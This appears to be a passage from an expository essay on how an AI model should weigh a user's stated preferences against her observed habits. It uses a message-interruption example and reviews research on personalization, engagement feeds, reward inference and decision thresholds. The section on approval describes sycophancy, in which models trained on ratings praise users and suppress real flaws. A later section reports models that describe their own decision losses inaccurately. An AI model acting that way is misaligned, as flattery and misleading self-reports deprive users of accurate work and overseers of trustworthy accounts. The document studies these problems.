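With messages, we have treated all the losses as the user's own. When her father may have fallen, some of the loss is his. Suppose a needless drive is a loss of 1 unit for her. If he has fallen and nobody comes, she loses 1.5 units through worry and later trouble, and he loses 7.5. At a 25% chance of a fall, phoning her has an expected loss of 0.75, all of it hers. Staying silent has an expected loss of about 0.38 for her and 1.88 for him. With these losses, the assistant should phone when the chance of a fall is above 40% if it counts only her losses, or above 10% if it counts his as well.

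Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment applies here. If the thought of her father on the floor makes her miserable, she feels sympathy, and her misery is part of the 1.5. If she thinks leaving him there would be wrong, and would act on that belief even if his being there didn't make her feel worse, she has a commitment. Acting on a commitment can mean choosing something that is worse for oneself. Her commitment is evident in what she says but not in when she drives over, so an assistant that learned only from her habits would miss it.

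*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "indirect stakeholders" for people who are affected by a system they don't use, such as the patients of a doctor who uses an AI system to take notes. Her father is an indirect stakeholder, and his interests are a reason to phone her at 25%, whatever her true preference is.

| Approach | Message at 25% | Possible fall at 25% |
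|---|---|---|
| Do what she said | Interrupt her | Phone her |
| Do what she does | Leave her alone | Stay silent |
| Look for an underlying preference | Depends on which signal the designer corrects | The same, and it still leaves out what her father wants |
| Ask what she endorses on reflection | Depends on what she concludes, and under what conditions | Probably phone her, but her father's views count too |

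When a mistake could harm someone else, the assistant should sometimes follow the user's habits over her words. Huckleberry Finn, another of Arpaly's examples, believes he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but doesn't. On her reading, he is responding to the fact that Jim is a person like him, which his stated principles leave out. Likewise, if the user had said that a needless drive was as bad as a miss, but always drove over at 10%, the assistant should follow her habits. It should also find out what her father thinks, because he may hate having people check on him, and neither of her ratios necessarily accounts for that.

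### Mistakes, second chances and permission

If a user's stated and behavioral asymmetries disagree because she holds a false belief or misunderstood a question, correcting the mistake may remove the conflict. Without independent evidence of a mistake, calling her habits irrational or her words insincere is only a way of favoring one over the other.

It also matters whether she can recover from the assistant's errors. She will soon notice if it interrupts her too often, and can then raise the threshold, but if it interrupts her too rarely, she may not find out about an urgent message until it is too late to reply. That is a reason to try 10% before 40%. For a filter that permanently deletes suspected spam, the false alarm is the error she can't undo, so the same reasoning favors whichever ratio deletes less. However, the assistant shouldn't count permanence twice. Her 9 may already reflect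 that some misses can't be put right, and the only extra reason for caution is that a recoverable error gives her a chance to correct the ratio.

The choice also depends on what she has authorized. Infante and colleagues discuss Sunstein and Thaler's example of a cafeteria director whose placement of the food unavoidably influences what customers eat. An assistant also has to use some threshold, but the person it affects can tell it which one to use. If she has set 10% and the assistant uses 40% without telling her because it infers that she would be happier, it is overriding her instruction for her own good, which is paternalism even though the evidence comes from her own choices. Infante and colleagues point out that describing people's choices as mistakes makes paternalism easier to accept, because the planner then seems to be applying those people's own judgment.

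If she tells the assistant to learn from how she handles her messages, using 40% is no longer paternalistic, because she has asked it to follow her habits. But permission to learn which senders matter to her doesn't allow the assistant to override a threshold she has set. She also can't consent on her father's behalf to his waiting longer on the floor.

The assistant should therefore interrupt her for the message at 25% if she asked for a 10% threshold and knew roughly how many interruptions that would mean. If she only said that a miss was nine times as bad, her habits are a good reason to ask what she wants before relying on that number. If the assistant can't ask, but she has told it to learn from her habits, leaving her alone is defensible. After a jolt that is 25% likely to be a fall, it should phone her in all of these situations, unless her father has said he would rather it didn't.

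## What do current AI systems do when the two signals conflict?

Assistants built on language models can use both what a user says and what she does. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* that users' statements are often highly informative but scarce, so developers frequently rely on behavior. Ziems and colleagues treat it as an open question which signal should dominate when the two conflict. In practice, which one dominates often depends on what a developer happens to collect.

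### Where words and behavior enter

Developers usually train a chatbot on the judgments of many people, who rate answers or pick the better of two. These judgments shape how the model treats all users before it knows anything about them individually. Other signals come from the individual user.

| Signal | What it records | How a system can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | What she wants, now or in general | Reads it along with her request |
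| Rating | Whether she approved of one result | Trains on it, or updates her profile |
| Edit or correction | What she changed in one result | Updates her profile |
| Click, reply or delay | What she did and how quickly | Infers her interests or habits |
| Memory | A summary of earlier words and behavior | Looks it up for new requests |

A user can state a cost ratio outright only in words. An assistant's memory can omit where a preference came from. If its notes just read "dislikes interruptions," they don't show whether the user said so or the assistant inferred it from the messages she left.

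Researchers have started to test how models use stored preferences. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) examines whether models ignore a remembered preference, let it support the current task, or let it dominate. *Beyond Preference Following* (2026) describes a benchmark with conflicts between a person's usual writing preferences and a particular request. These conflicts are easier to resolve than one between a user's stated and behavioral asymmetries, because a request that departs from a habit may be an exception.

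### Thirteen choices against a written prompt

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared words and choices directly. They had 267 people in the United States choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. The participants then chose from 13 new pairs themselves. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, received only a participant's first 13 choices, and another received only their instructions. Any of the agents' picks could determine the participant's bonus, which gave people a reason to write clearly.

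| What the agent knew about a person | Share of her later choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Her choices in two easy problems | 68% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The agent's predictions were 9 percentage points more accurate when it knew all 13 of a person's choices than when it knew nothing about the person. Reading the instructions instead raised accuracy by 6 points. Two choices helped as much as the instructions if they came from the harder problems or from problems like Allais's. A standard economic model of risk preferences, fitted to the same 13 choices, predicted 75% correctly, so the agent used the choices about as well as the model did.

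The instructions that Claude wrote did about as well as the choices, which suggests that the information can be put into words but people struggle to do so. People's instructions averaged 239 characters and Claude's 1,546. Choices were the better guide for 46% of people, instructions were better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. People who broke expected utility theory more often in their first choices were harder to predict, especially from their instructions. People also had trouble telling which agent suited them. When Ellis and Huang asked people to pick an agent and one was better for them, only 56% picked it, which isn't significantly more than half.

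The two agents predicted different choices in 25% of cases. Each problem had two options, so exactly one agent was right when they disagreed. The choice-based agent was 3 points more accurate overall, so it must have been right in about 56% of the disagreements. Neither source was much better than a coin toss in the cases where an assistant would have to choose between them.

Ellis and Huang then gave a single agent both the choices and the instructions. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time. GPT-5.4, which faced a different set of conflicts, followed them 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang suggest that Anthropic's training emphasizes users' stated goals more, while OpenAI's relies on human feedback. But the two models differ in many other ways, and the experiment didn't vary how either was trained. How an assistant handles a conflict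 may therefore depend on which company's model it uses, even if nobody intended that.

These results don't show that choices deserve more weight than words. The benchmark was people's later choices, which favors an agent that has seen their earlier ones. If someone makes the same mistake in both rounds, an agent that copies it is scored as correct. For the user who says 9 but stops only at 40%, an agent trained on her record would predict her behavior well, and one that took her 9 literally would predict it badly, even if 9 was what she wanted. Participants could also look back at their choices while writing their instructions, so the instructions partly described their own behavior. And they were choosing between lotteries, so nobody had to say how much worse one error was than another.

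### Guessing preferences and motives

An assistant will usually have to learn from messier records than a list of lottery choices. For *PERSONAMEM-V2*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) generated conversations between a chatbot and 1,000 invented users, who mostly revealed their preferences in passing. For example, a user might ask for help with an email that mentions what she eats. OpenAI models available in 2025, including GPT-5, were right about these implicit preferences 37% to 48% of the time. Guessing would give 25% in the multiple-choice version. Reinforcement learning raised a much smaller model's accuracy to 53%, and a version that kept a short running summary of each user, instead of rereading everything, reached 55%.

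Accuracy was lower for preferences that went against stereotypes and for those that had changed. An assistant with the same weakness might assume that a doctor dreads missing a message because doctors usually do. The benchmark can't show which signal a model would follow in a conflict, though, because the researchers wrote down each invented user's true preference in advance.

*VIBE-BENCH* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests less direct inferences. In one task, a model must infer someone's personality from conversations about her work, then suggest a way of coping with distress suited to that personality. The personalization methods tested relied mostly on surface similarities between the old conversations and the new question. However, the answer key is based on average links between personality and coping strategies, so a particular person might prefer something else.

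*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to infer why people do things. It makes observations about someone's computer use, groups those that recur or conflict, and proposes a motive for each group. It then repeats the process on the motives. If a student says she wants to learn computer science but has a chatbot do her homework, the system might conclude that her other commitments leave too little time for learning. An assistant that copied her behavior would keep doing the homework.

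On a scale from −3 to 3, raters gave these inferences an average of 1.17 for depth, compared with −0.37 for an existing method. The existing method scored somewhat higher on accuracy, 1.72 to 1.30. Zhao and colleagues also had 12 people use an agent guided by the inferred motives, after it had observed their computers for at least four days. Its proposed actions got better ratings for addressing people's underlying needs and similar ones for immediate usefulness.

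This approach is promising when a user's words and habits conflict because it tries to explain both. But many motives can fit the same record, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies. The assistant will probably follow the user's stated ratio if it decides that she leaves messages unanswered because she is overwhelmed, but follow her behavior if it decides that she is protecting her concentration.

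### Feeds that follow engagement

The best-studied conflict between stated and revealed preferences is in social media feeds, which usually rank posts by predicted engagement, such as replies, likes and viewing time. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how ranking by engagement can fail even when a platform's only goal is its users' welfare. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, although the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

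In their model, each user has a deliberate self and an impulsive self. The deliberate self decides whether to open the app, and would like to leave once she has had enough. The impulsive self sometimes moves on to the next item before she can. Let v be the average value of an item while she is still interested, and W the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item, her interest continues with probability q, and the impulsive self carries on regardless with probability p. Her expected benefit from a visit is

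(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p),

and the expected number of items she views is

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

In both formulas, the first term covers the items she is glad to see, and the second covers those she views after she would rather have left. If the expected benefit is negative, she doesn't open the app. Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8.

| Pull of the next item (p) | Items viewed | Benefit to her |
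|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | None, because she stays away | 0 |

If a platform makes its posts steadily harder to put down, a user's visits will double in length to 10 items, and then she will stop visiting. Her visits are longest at the point where she gets no benefit from them. The platform could also have reached 10 items by holding her interest for longer, with p at 0 and q at 0.9, and her benefit would then have been 10. The platform can't distinguish these cases by the length of her visits.

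In this model, if posts that are harder to put down are also more valuable to the user, engagement and benefit can rise together for a while before they diverge. The model assumes that the deliberate self's preferences are the real ones. It explains how behavior can mislead a platform if that is true, but gives no reason to believe it.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured the conflict on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets the engagement algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then said whether they wanted to see tweets like these, without being told which list the tweets came from.

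People rated the tweets the algorithm chose slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. The algorithm's selection also contained more anger and more hostility toward political opponents. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement feed, so their behavior favored it more clearly than their answers did. The two signals roughly agreed for most tweets and conflicted mainly on political ones. An assistant might likewise find that a user's words and habits match for most of her messages but not for those from one difficult colleague.

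The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the platform has since changed its name and its algorithm. More recent work has found similar results. Stanford HAI's *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees with You* describes a study that found a mismatch between the content of X's main feed and users' stated values. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged news feeds for themselves. Their feeds were less similar to an engagement-maximizing feed than random feeds were, so ranking by engagement matched their stated preferences worse than ignoring engagement did.

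Relying on statements alone also has drawbacks. *Compass* (2026) notes that building a feed from scratch takes a lot of effort and gives up the benefits of learning from behavior. Most people say little about what they want to see, just as most users will never give an assistant a cost ratio.

### When approval rewards agreement

A user's explicit feedback can also conflict with what she says she wants. She might ask for blunt criticism of her reports but give higher ratings to praise. If a developer trains the model to earn high ratings, it will learn to praise her reports instead. This is an example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy.

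This can happen even if she doesn't enjoy flattery. Suppose she says that missing a flaw in a report is 9 times as bad as raising a needless objection. A needless objection annoys her immediately, so she always gives it a thumbs-down. But she notices only one in six missed flaws in time to rate the answer. Every thumbs-down counts the same, so a model trained to avoid them would act as if a missed flaw were one-sixth as bad as a needless objection. It would raise a problem only if it was at least 86% sure the problem was real.

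A finer rating scale would only partly fix this. If she took off 9 points for each missed flaw she noticed and 1 point for each needless objection, her ratings would imply a ratio of 1.5 and a threshold of 40%. Her behavioral asymmetry for messages is the same, but here the ratio would result from the flaws she never saw, not from her habits or values. Thumbs-downs alone would imply a ratio of 1 even if she noticed every flaw, because each one counts the same however bad the error.

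Milli and colleagues' data provide some evidence that ranking tweets by what users say they want favors tweets they agree with. They built a third feed from the tweets each user said they most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

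The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of them, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. Someone may also want agreeable posts in her feed but honest criticism of her reports. Still, the result is a reason not to treat approval as the reliable signal and clicks as the corrupt one. Approval of a single answer is closer to behavior than to a considered statement about which errors matter, because the user gives it in the moment and sees only part of what happened.

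### Acting on the costs a user states

Experiments on this question test whether a model can act on a ratio the user states, such as a miss being 9 times as bad as a false alarm. They haven't also given the model a record of choices implying a different ratio, so they don't test which of the two it would follow.

In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) had models read patient descriptions and decide whether to recommend emergency care. In separate queries, the models estimated the probability that each patient needed it, which let the researchers infer a cost ratio from the decisions. When the prompt gave no ratio, the implied ratios varied widely, depending on the model and how much it reasoned before deciding.

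The researchers then told the models how much worse a missed emergency was than a needless referral, using seven ratios from 0.01 to 100. GPT-5.4 followed the ratios closely, even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek V4 models did so when they reasoned first, but otherwise barely responded. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes. An assistant that under-adjusted in this way, treating the user's ratio of 9 as 4, would interrupt her at a 20% probability, which matches neither her words nor her habits. Most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated, so even a model that applied the ratio perfectly could interrupt her at the wrong times.

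Models can have stated and behavioral asymmetries of their own. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) had earlier models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, diagnose patients or defer the decision, and also asked them what losses they were using. The models tended to describe a miss as worse, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied. The general losses they described predicted only 24% to 58% of their decisions, even with just three options.

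Costs inferred from the decisions did better, matching 61% to 82% of them, partly because the researchers had fitted the costs to those same decisions. So if an assistant tells the user that it is treating a miss as 9 times as bad, she shouldn't rely on that statement. She could learn more by checking which messages it interrupts her for.

Adding a probability to the prompt changed the loss function these models acted on. The models decided more consistently but deferred less, as if deferring now carried a larger loss. A designer who adds an urgency score to each message could therefore unintentionally change how the assistant weighs errors.

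A model should also recognize when it doesn't have enough information to choose. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin and colleagues gave six small models decision problems with asymmetric costs. In half of the problems, they replaced one or both error costs with irrelevant text of the same length. For example, a problem might include the cost of letting a student drop out, but not the cost of offering support to a student who would have stayed.

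When the models answered directly, they correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was missing, in 11% to 43% of problems. A model that always reported nothing missing would have scored 50%. Reasoning step by step or seeing a worked example helped the larger models, but none got above 87%. After fine-tuning on similar problems, the smallest Gemma model reached 85% and the other five reached at least 93%.

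Even when the models had both costs, between a quarter and a half of their direct answers contradicted their own stated probabilities. Fine-tuning on worked calculations cut this to under 2% for three of the larger models when the costs came in a familiar form. The training transferred well to new subjects, but less well to new ways of presenting costs, such as a bet instead of an insurance policy. This matters in practice because users will describe costs in their own words, rarely as two numbers in a standard format.

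Training one model to both spot missing costs and make the decision worked less well than using two models, so Yamin and colleagues had one fine-tuned model check whether both costs were present and pass complete problems to another, which made the decision. For five of the six models, this system handled 88% to 99% of problems correctly. A user who says only that misses are worse hasn't said how much worse, and an assistant with such a check could recognize that it doesn't yet have a decision threshold.

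## How could a preference-learning system detect the conflict and act on it?

Current models rarely detect when a user's requests conflict. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (Wang, Zhu and Ning, 2026) tested 16 models on conversations in which a new request was incompatible with an earlier one that the user hadn't withdrawn. For example, a user might ask for a trip suited to a wife and children, then add a late-night jazz show. On average, the models pointed out the conflict in 20% of cases, and the best did so in 32%. When asked to classify each request, they detected 25% of the conflicts on average, and the best detected 53%. A small model trained on about 2,500 synthetic examples did better than Claude Opus 4.8. *PACE* (2026) describes a similar test, with requests that look normal alone but conflict with facts an assistant has stored about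 the user.

A conflict between a stated ratio and months of choices is probably harder to notice, because the ratio implied by the choices has to be calculated. An assistant should therefore run an explicit check instead of relying on its language model to detect the conflict. The procedure described here is a proposal, though many of its parts are established.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
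| Keep separate records of words and choices | A proposal that uses known ways of estimating each threshold |
| Test whether one threshold explains both | Standard statistics, applied to a new problem |
| Look for a cause | Methods tested on robots and in simulations, in a proposed order |
| Ask about cases where the answer matters | An established principle for choosing questions |
| Pick a threshold if the conflict remains | Exact arithmetic, but the rule and the scale are judgments |
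| Watch for feedback, and evaluate the results | Proposals |

### Keeping two records

If an assistant keeps one running estimate of the user's cost ratio, each new signal moves the estimate, and the conflict between her words and her choices stays hidden. The assistant should keep a separate record for each. In the running example, the two records might look like this after a few months.

| | Stated | Behavioral |
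|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Plausible range | 0.05 to 0.18 | 0.35 to 0.45 |
| Evidence | Answers to three differently worded questions | 100 decisions she made herself |
| Dates | March | April to June |
| Context | Work messages on weekdays | The same, with the assistant off |

The stated range reflects how much her answers varied with the wording, and the behavioral range comes from fitting a curve to her decisions. The dates show whether she made the statement before or after the choices. A statement made afterward may have drifted toward her habits. Recording the context keeps the assistant from comparing what she said about work with what she does on vacation.

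### Merging the records too early

Researchers already have a general way to combine words and choices. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every signal from a person as a choice from a set of options. The system lists the options she had, works out what each would lead it to do, and assumes that she tends to pick options with better results. If V is the value of those results by her standards, then

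probability of choosing an option = e^(βV) / the sum of e^(βV) over all her options.

β measures how consistently she picks the better option, as k did in the curve fitted earlier to her decisions. When she clicks "later" on a message, she is choosing between two buttons. When she says "nine times as bad," she is choosing among all the ratios she could have named, each of which would lead to a certain number of interruptions and misses. Switching the assistant off is also a choice, because she could have let it continue.

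Jeon and colleagues then suggest combining signals by multiplying their probabilities, which is correct if the signals are independent once we know what she wants. Suppose the ranges in the table are 95% ranges, and the uncertainty about each cost ratio follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying gives a threshold of about 0.36, with a range from 0.32 to 0.41. That range is slightly narrower than the behavioral one, although the two sources contradict each other. The result also depends on how many decisions she has made. With only the first ten, the same calculation gives about 0.13.

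*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) argues that a system should become less certain when its sources conflict. In the paper's example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A system that learns from language confidently infers that she prefers toast, and one that learns from choices confidently infers cake. At least one of them has a mistaken model of Alice. She may have mentioned toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat better but give in to temptation. Under the two models, any preference she could have makes one of the signals very unlikely, so multiplying the probabilities gives a tiny number for every preference. Rescaling these numbers to add up to 1 makes an arbitrary result look like a confident answer.

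Newer methods combine different kinds of feedback better, but this problem remains. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) fits six kinds of feedback into Jeon and colleagues' framework. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) learns a single reward function from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops. On one small navigation task, this method scored 100, which is about the best possible, while averaging separately learned reward functions scored 55.

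Baur and colleagues also corrupted one kind of feedback at a time in their navigation tasks. The method kept at least 90% of its performance when the comparisons, ratings or stops were less reliable than it assumed, but only 38% to 50% when the demonstrations were. Each task had only one demonstration, alongside 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. Demonstrations are the closest equivalent to the user handling her own messages, so this result is a reason not to rely on other evidence to make up for trusting her behavior too much. However, all the feedback was simulated, and the corrupted signals were noisy, whereas the user's words and habits differ consistently.

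### Testing for a single threshold

The simplest test is whether any threshold lies within both the stated and behavioral ranges. After her first ten decisions, the behavioral range ran from 0.11 to 0.69, so a threshold of 0.15 would have fit both her words and her choices. After 100 decisions, no threshold fit both. The test is conservative, because two estimates can differ significantly even if their ranges overlap slightly.

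A quicker test compares the two thresholds directly. Suppose one of them governs her behavior and she follows it 80% of the time. If it is 0.10, she will leave a 25% message only 20% of the time, and if it is 0.40, she will leave it 80% of the time. Each message she leaves in the disagreement region therefore favors 0.40 by 4 to 1, and three of them favor it by 64 to 1. Each message she stops for in that region favors 0.10 by 4 to 1, and messages outside it favor neither threshold.

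How convincing 64 to 1 is depends on what the assistant believed beforehand. If it considered her stated threshold ten times as likely to govern her behavior, the odds after three messages are only 6.4 to 1 for the other threshold. Checking after every decision also makes a misleading result more likely, but if 0.10 does govern her behavior, the probability that the evidence against it ever reaches 64 to 1 is only 1 in 64.

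The assumption that she follows her threshold 80% of the time matters more. If she follows it only 60% of the time, each decision shifts the odds by 1.5 to 1 and three shift them by about 3.4 to 1, so the assistant needs 11 that agree to pass 64 to 1. She should also be less consistent near her threshold. On a logistic curve with k = 10, leaving a message at 25% favors a threshold of 0.40 over 0.10 by about 4.5 to 1. Leaving one at 12% favors it by only 2 to 1, because someone with a threshold of 0.10 would often leave that message too. Leaving one at 38% favors it by almost 10 to 1.

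The decisions must also be independent. If she left three messages because she was in one long meeting, they are closer to one piece of evidence than three. If she leaves about half the messages in the region, neither threshold may be right, so the assistant should also compare both with a threshold between them.

### Looking for a cause

Passing this test shows only that 0.10 doesn't describe what she does. The assistant can start with checks that don't disturb her, such as comparing its urgency scores with how the messages turned out and seeing whether the conflict appears only with certain senders or at certain times. It can then ask her how likely a few messages are to be urgent, and rephrase the question about errors, such as by asking whether she would accept 75 needless interruptions a week to catch 25 urgent messages. If her answers to rephrased questions imply ratios anywhere from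 1.5 to 9, her stated ratio was too imprecise to contradict her habits.

Missing costs are harder to find. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) introduces a test for a robot arm that learns from people who guide it by hand. The robot assumes that they care about some mix of efficiency, keeping a cup near the table and keeping it away from a laptop. Most methods estimate only the mix and fix β, which measures how closely people's actions follow their goals, in advance. This method estimates both. When a person moved the cup near the table, a little clumsily, the robot found the right goal with a fairly high β. In a simulated demonstration, the goal was to keep the cup away from someone's body, which wasn't on the robot's list. Every mix fit badly, and the most likely values of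 β were the lowest. When β is low for every hypothesis, the robot can stop and ask what it has missed.

An assistant could treat k the same way. Suppose the user leaves every message during meetings and stops for almost every message at other times. She will sometimes leave a message at 80% and stop for one at 15%, so no threshold fits well, and the estimate of k falls. The assistant should then ask about her circumstances instead of using the best-fitting threshold.

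But in the running example, this test would miss the factor most likely to be left out of the loss function, which is the effort of finding her phone. If that effort is always the same, her choices still switch cleanly at 40%, and k stays high. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can sometimes explain a person's input well even when what she wants isn't on its list. Only data in which the effort varies can help, so the assistant could compare days when her phone is on the desk with days when it's in her bag.

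Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, a tiny error in the model of a person's behavior can make the inferred reward almost completely wrong. To construct this case, though, they had to change the person's behavior at exactly the points where the robot had observed her. They also prove that if behavior responds smoothly to what people want, the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. For the user, this smoothness condition roughly means that raising the loss from a miss never makes her less willing to stop.

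The second result is reassuring only if the model is nearly right. If her true ratio is 9 and she stops at 40% because of something missing from the assistant's model, the model is far from her behavior, and the guarantee allows a large error. *Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that treating a systematic bias as random noise harmed inference much more than the bias itself did. In one case, a short-sighted person walked toward a nearby reward because she couldn't see a better one further off, and the system inferred that she preferred the nearby one. So if the user overweights immediate annoyance, an assistant that models this bias will learn more about her than one that treats her mistakes as random.

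### Asking where the answer matters

Jeon and colleagues propose choosing the question with the highest expected information after subtracting the burden on the person. Suppose the assistant assigns equal probability to thresholds of 10% and 40%, and an 80% chance that her answer will fit her true threshold. Asking whether she wants an interruption for a 25% message then provides about 0.28 bits of information, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. Asking about a 60% message provides none, because she would say yes with either threshold. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) extends this idea by also selecting the situations in which people give feedback.

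Information is valuable only if it changes what the assistant does. Suppose loss is measured in false alarms and each question adds 0.3. Without asking, the assistant would do best to interrupt her for the 25% message. If her ratio is 1.5, that is the wrong choice and adds an expected loss of 0.375. There is a 50% chance that her ratio is 1.5, so the expected loss from not knowing it is about 0.19, and a question about her preferences isn't worth asking for a single message. But if she gets 100 such messages a week, one accurate answer covering them all saves nearly 19 false alarms' worth of loss every week. The assistant should therefore ask about a rule, using a message in the disagreement region as the example.

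The system shouldn't just ask the user whether to trust her words or her habits, since Ellis and Huang found that people were bad at judging which would better predict their choices. It should also avoid reporting conflicts that don't exist. *ConInstruct* (2025), which tests models on instructions with conflicting requirements, treats pointing out the conflict and asking the user as the best response, but also records how often a model asks for clarification when there is no conflict.

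Asking people questions can also make them less careful afterward. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or an apartment. The assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences before answering. Two of every three answers broke a requirement in the person's instructions.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
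|---|---|---|
| Accepted the answer unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

People who had answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check its answers. Accepting more answers was partly justified, because the answers fit their preferences better, but that doesn't explain why they also accepted more faulty ones. They were more likely to accept a faulty answer when the fault concerned something the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it didn't (43%). So if an assistant asks a user about interruptions and then hears no complaints, that is only weak evidence that it chose the right threshold.

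### Choosing a threshold when the conflict remains

Suppose the assistant has checked her beliefs, reworded its questions and found no loss it had left out, and she still says 9 and acts on 1.5. The arguments for following her words, her habits, an underlying preference or her considered judgment don't produce a number by themselves. The table shows the weekly loss from several rules, measured in false alarms, for the 100 messages a week at 25%. As before, discreetly asking whether a message is urgent adds 0.3 to the loss and always gets the right answer.

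| Rule | What the assistant does | Loss if her ratio is 9 | Loss if her ratio is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defer to her words | Interrupts her for all 100 | 75 | 75 |
| Defer to her habits | Leaves all 100 | 225 | 37.5 |
| Use a threshold in between | Treats all 100 the same way | 75 or 225 | 75 or 37.5 |
| Ask about every message | Interrupts her for the 25 urgent ones | 30 | 30 |

Asking every time comes out best on the assumption that the hundredth question bothers her no more than the first. If she gets so tired of the questions that each adds 0.5 to her loss, a hundred of them add 50, and at a ratio of 1.5 she would be better off if the assistant left all her messages alone. People in the revision experiments also left more conflicts unresolved when they faced more of them. Asking every time makes more sense for a few important decisions a month than for an inbox.

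An intermediate threshold splits the messages in the disagreement region, handling some the way she says she wants and the rest the way her habits suggest. It doesn't compromise on any single message, so at 25% she still gets entirely one or the other.

The assistant could choose such a threshold by minimizing the largest regret. For each message, it calculates how much it would lose by interrupting her if her behavioral ratio is right, and by leaving her alone if her stated ratio is right, then takes the action with the smaller loss. If the two error costs add up to 1, the regrets are equal at 0.25, halfway between her two thresholds, so the assistant should interrupt her above 0.25.

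If a false alarm always costs 1, the regret of interrupting her is (1 − p) − 1.5p, or 1 − 2.5p, and the regret of leaving her alone is 9p − (1 − p), or 10p − 1. The two are equal at p = 0.16, so the system should now interrupt her for a message with p = 0.2, even though nothing about her has changed.

| What stays the same under both ratios | Threshold with the smallest maximum regret |
|---|---|
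| The cost of a false alarm | 0.16 |
| The product of the two costs | 0.21 |
| The sum of the two costs | 0.25 |
| The cost of a miss | 0.28 |

Averaging has the same problem. The average of her two ratios is 5.25, which gives a threshold of 0.16, while the average of her two thresholds is 0.25. Averaging the two loss functions equally always gives the same threshold as minimizing the largest regret on the same scale. The two regrets are equal when interrupting her is better under one loss function by exactly as much as leaving her alone is better under the other, and at that point both actions have the same average loss.

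Laidlaw and Russell scale the costs to add up to 1, which is harmless when there is only one loss function to estimate. But this means dividing the costs by their sum, which, if a false alarm costs 1, is 10 for her stated ratio and 2.5 for her behavioral one. The losses under her stated ratio therefore shrink four times as much, and a compromise that weights the two equally moves toward her behavioral ratio.

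A designer should fix the scale using whichever cost is better known. The user experiences every interruption, so its cost is probably similar whichever ratio is right, and the uncertainty is about how much a miss matters, which favors 0.16. If a missed deadline always brings the same fine but nobody knows how much interruptions harm her work, 0.28 is more reasonable. This is a judgment about her circumstances, and the assistant should be able to tell her what it assumed.

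Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), a method from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, keeps more of the uncertainty. It starts with two conflicting reward functions and simulates someone who follows the first a random share of the time and the second otherwise. It then finds a single reward function that would explain the mixed behavior. Repeating this with different shares produces a distribution of reward functions, each of which leads to behavior that is, on average, between what the original two recommend. For the assistant, the numbers of false alarms and misses would fall between those from thresholds of 0.10 and 0.40.

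Acting on any reward function from this distribution is provably never worse, by the person's true standards, than acting on the worse of the original two. No method of combining the two can guarantee more, but the assistant can still do as badly as if it had trusted the wrong source completely. The guarantee also assumes that the assistant works in the same setting where it learned.

One experiment compared MIRD with six other methods in a simulated kitchen where one reward function rewarded only cake and the other only toast. A sensible agent would make dough, which both need, and then wait to learn more. When the reward for toast was larger than the reward for cake, some methods favored toast just because of that difference in scale. MIRD and a variant of it did so least often, though they occasionally did nothing at all.

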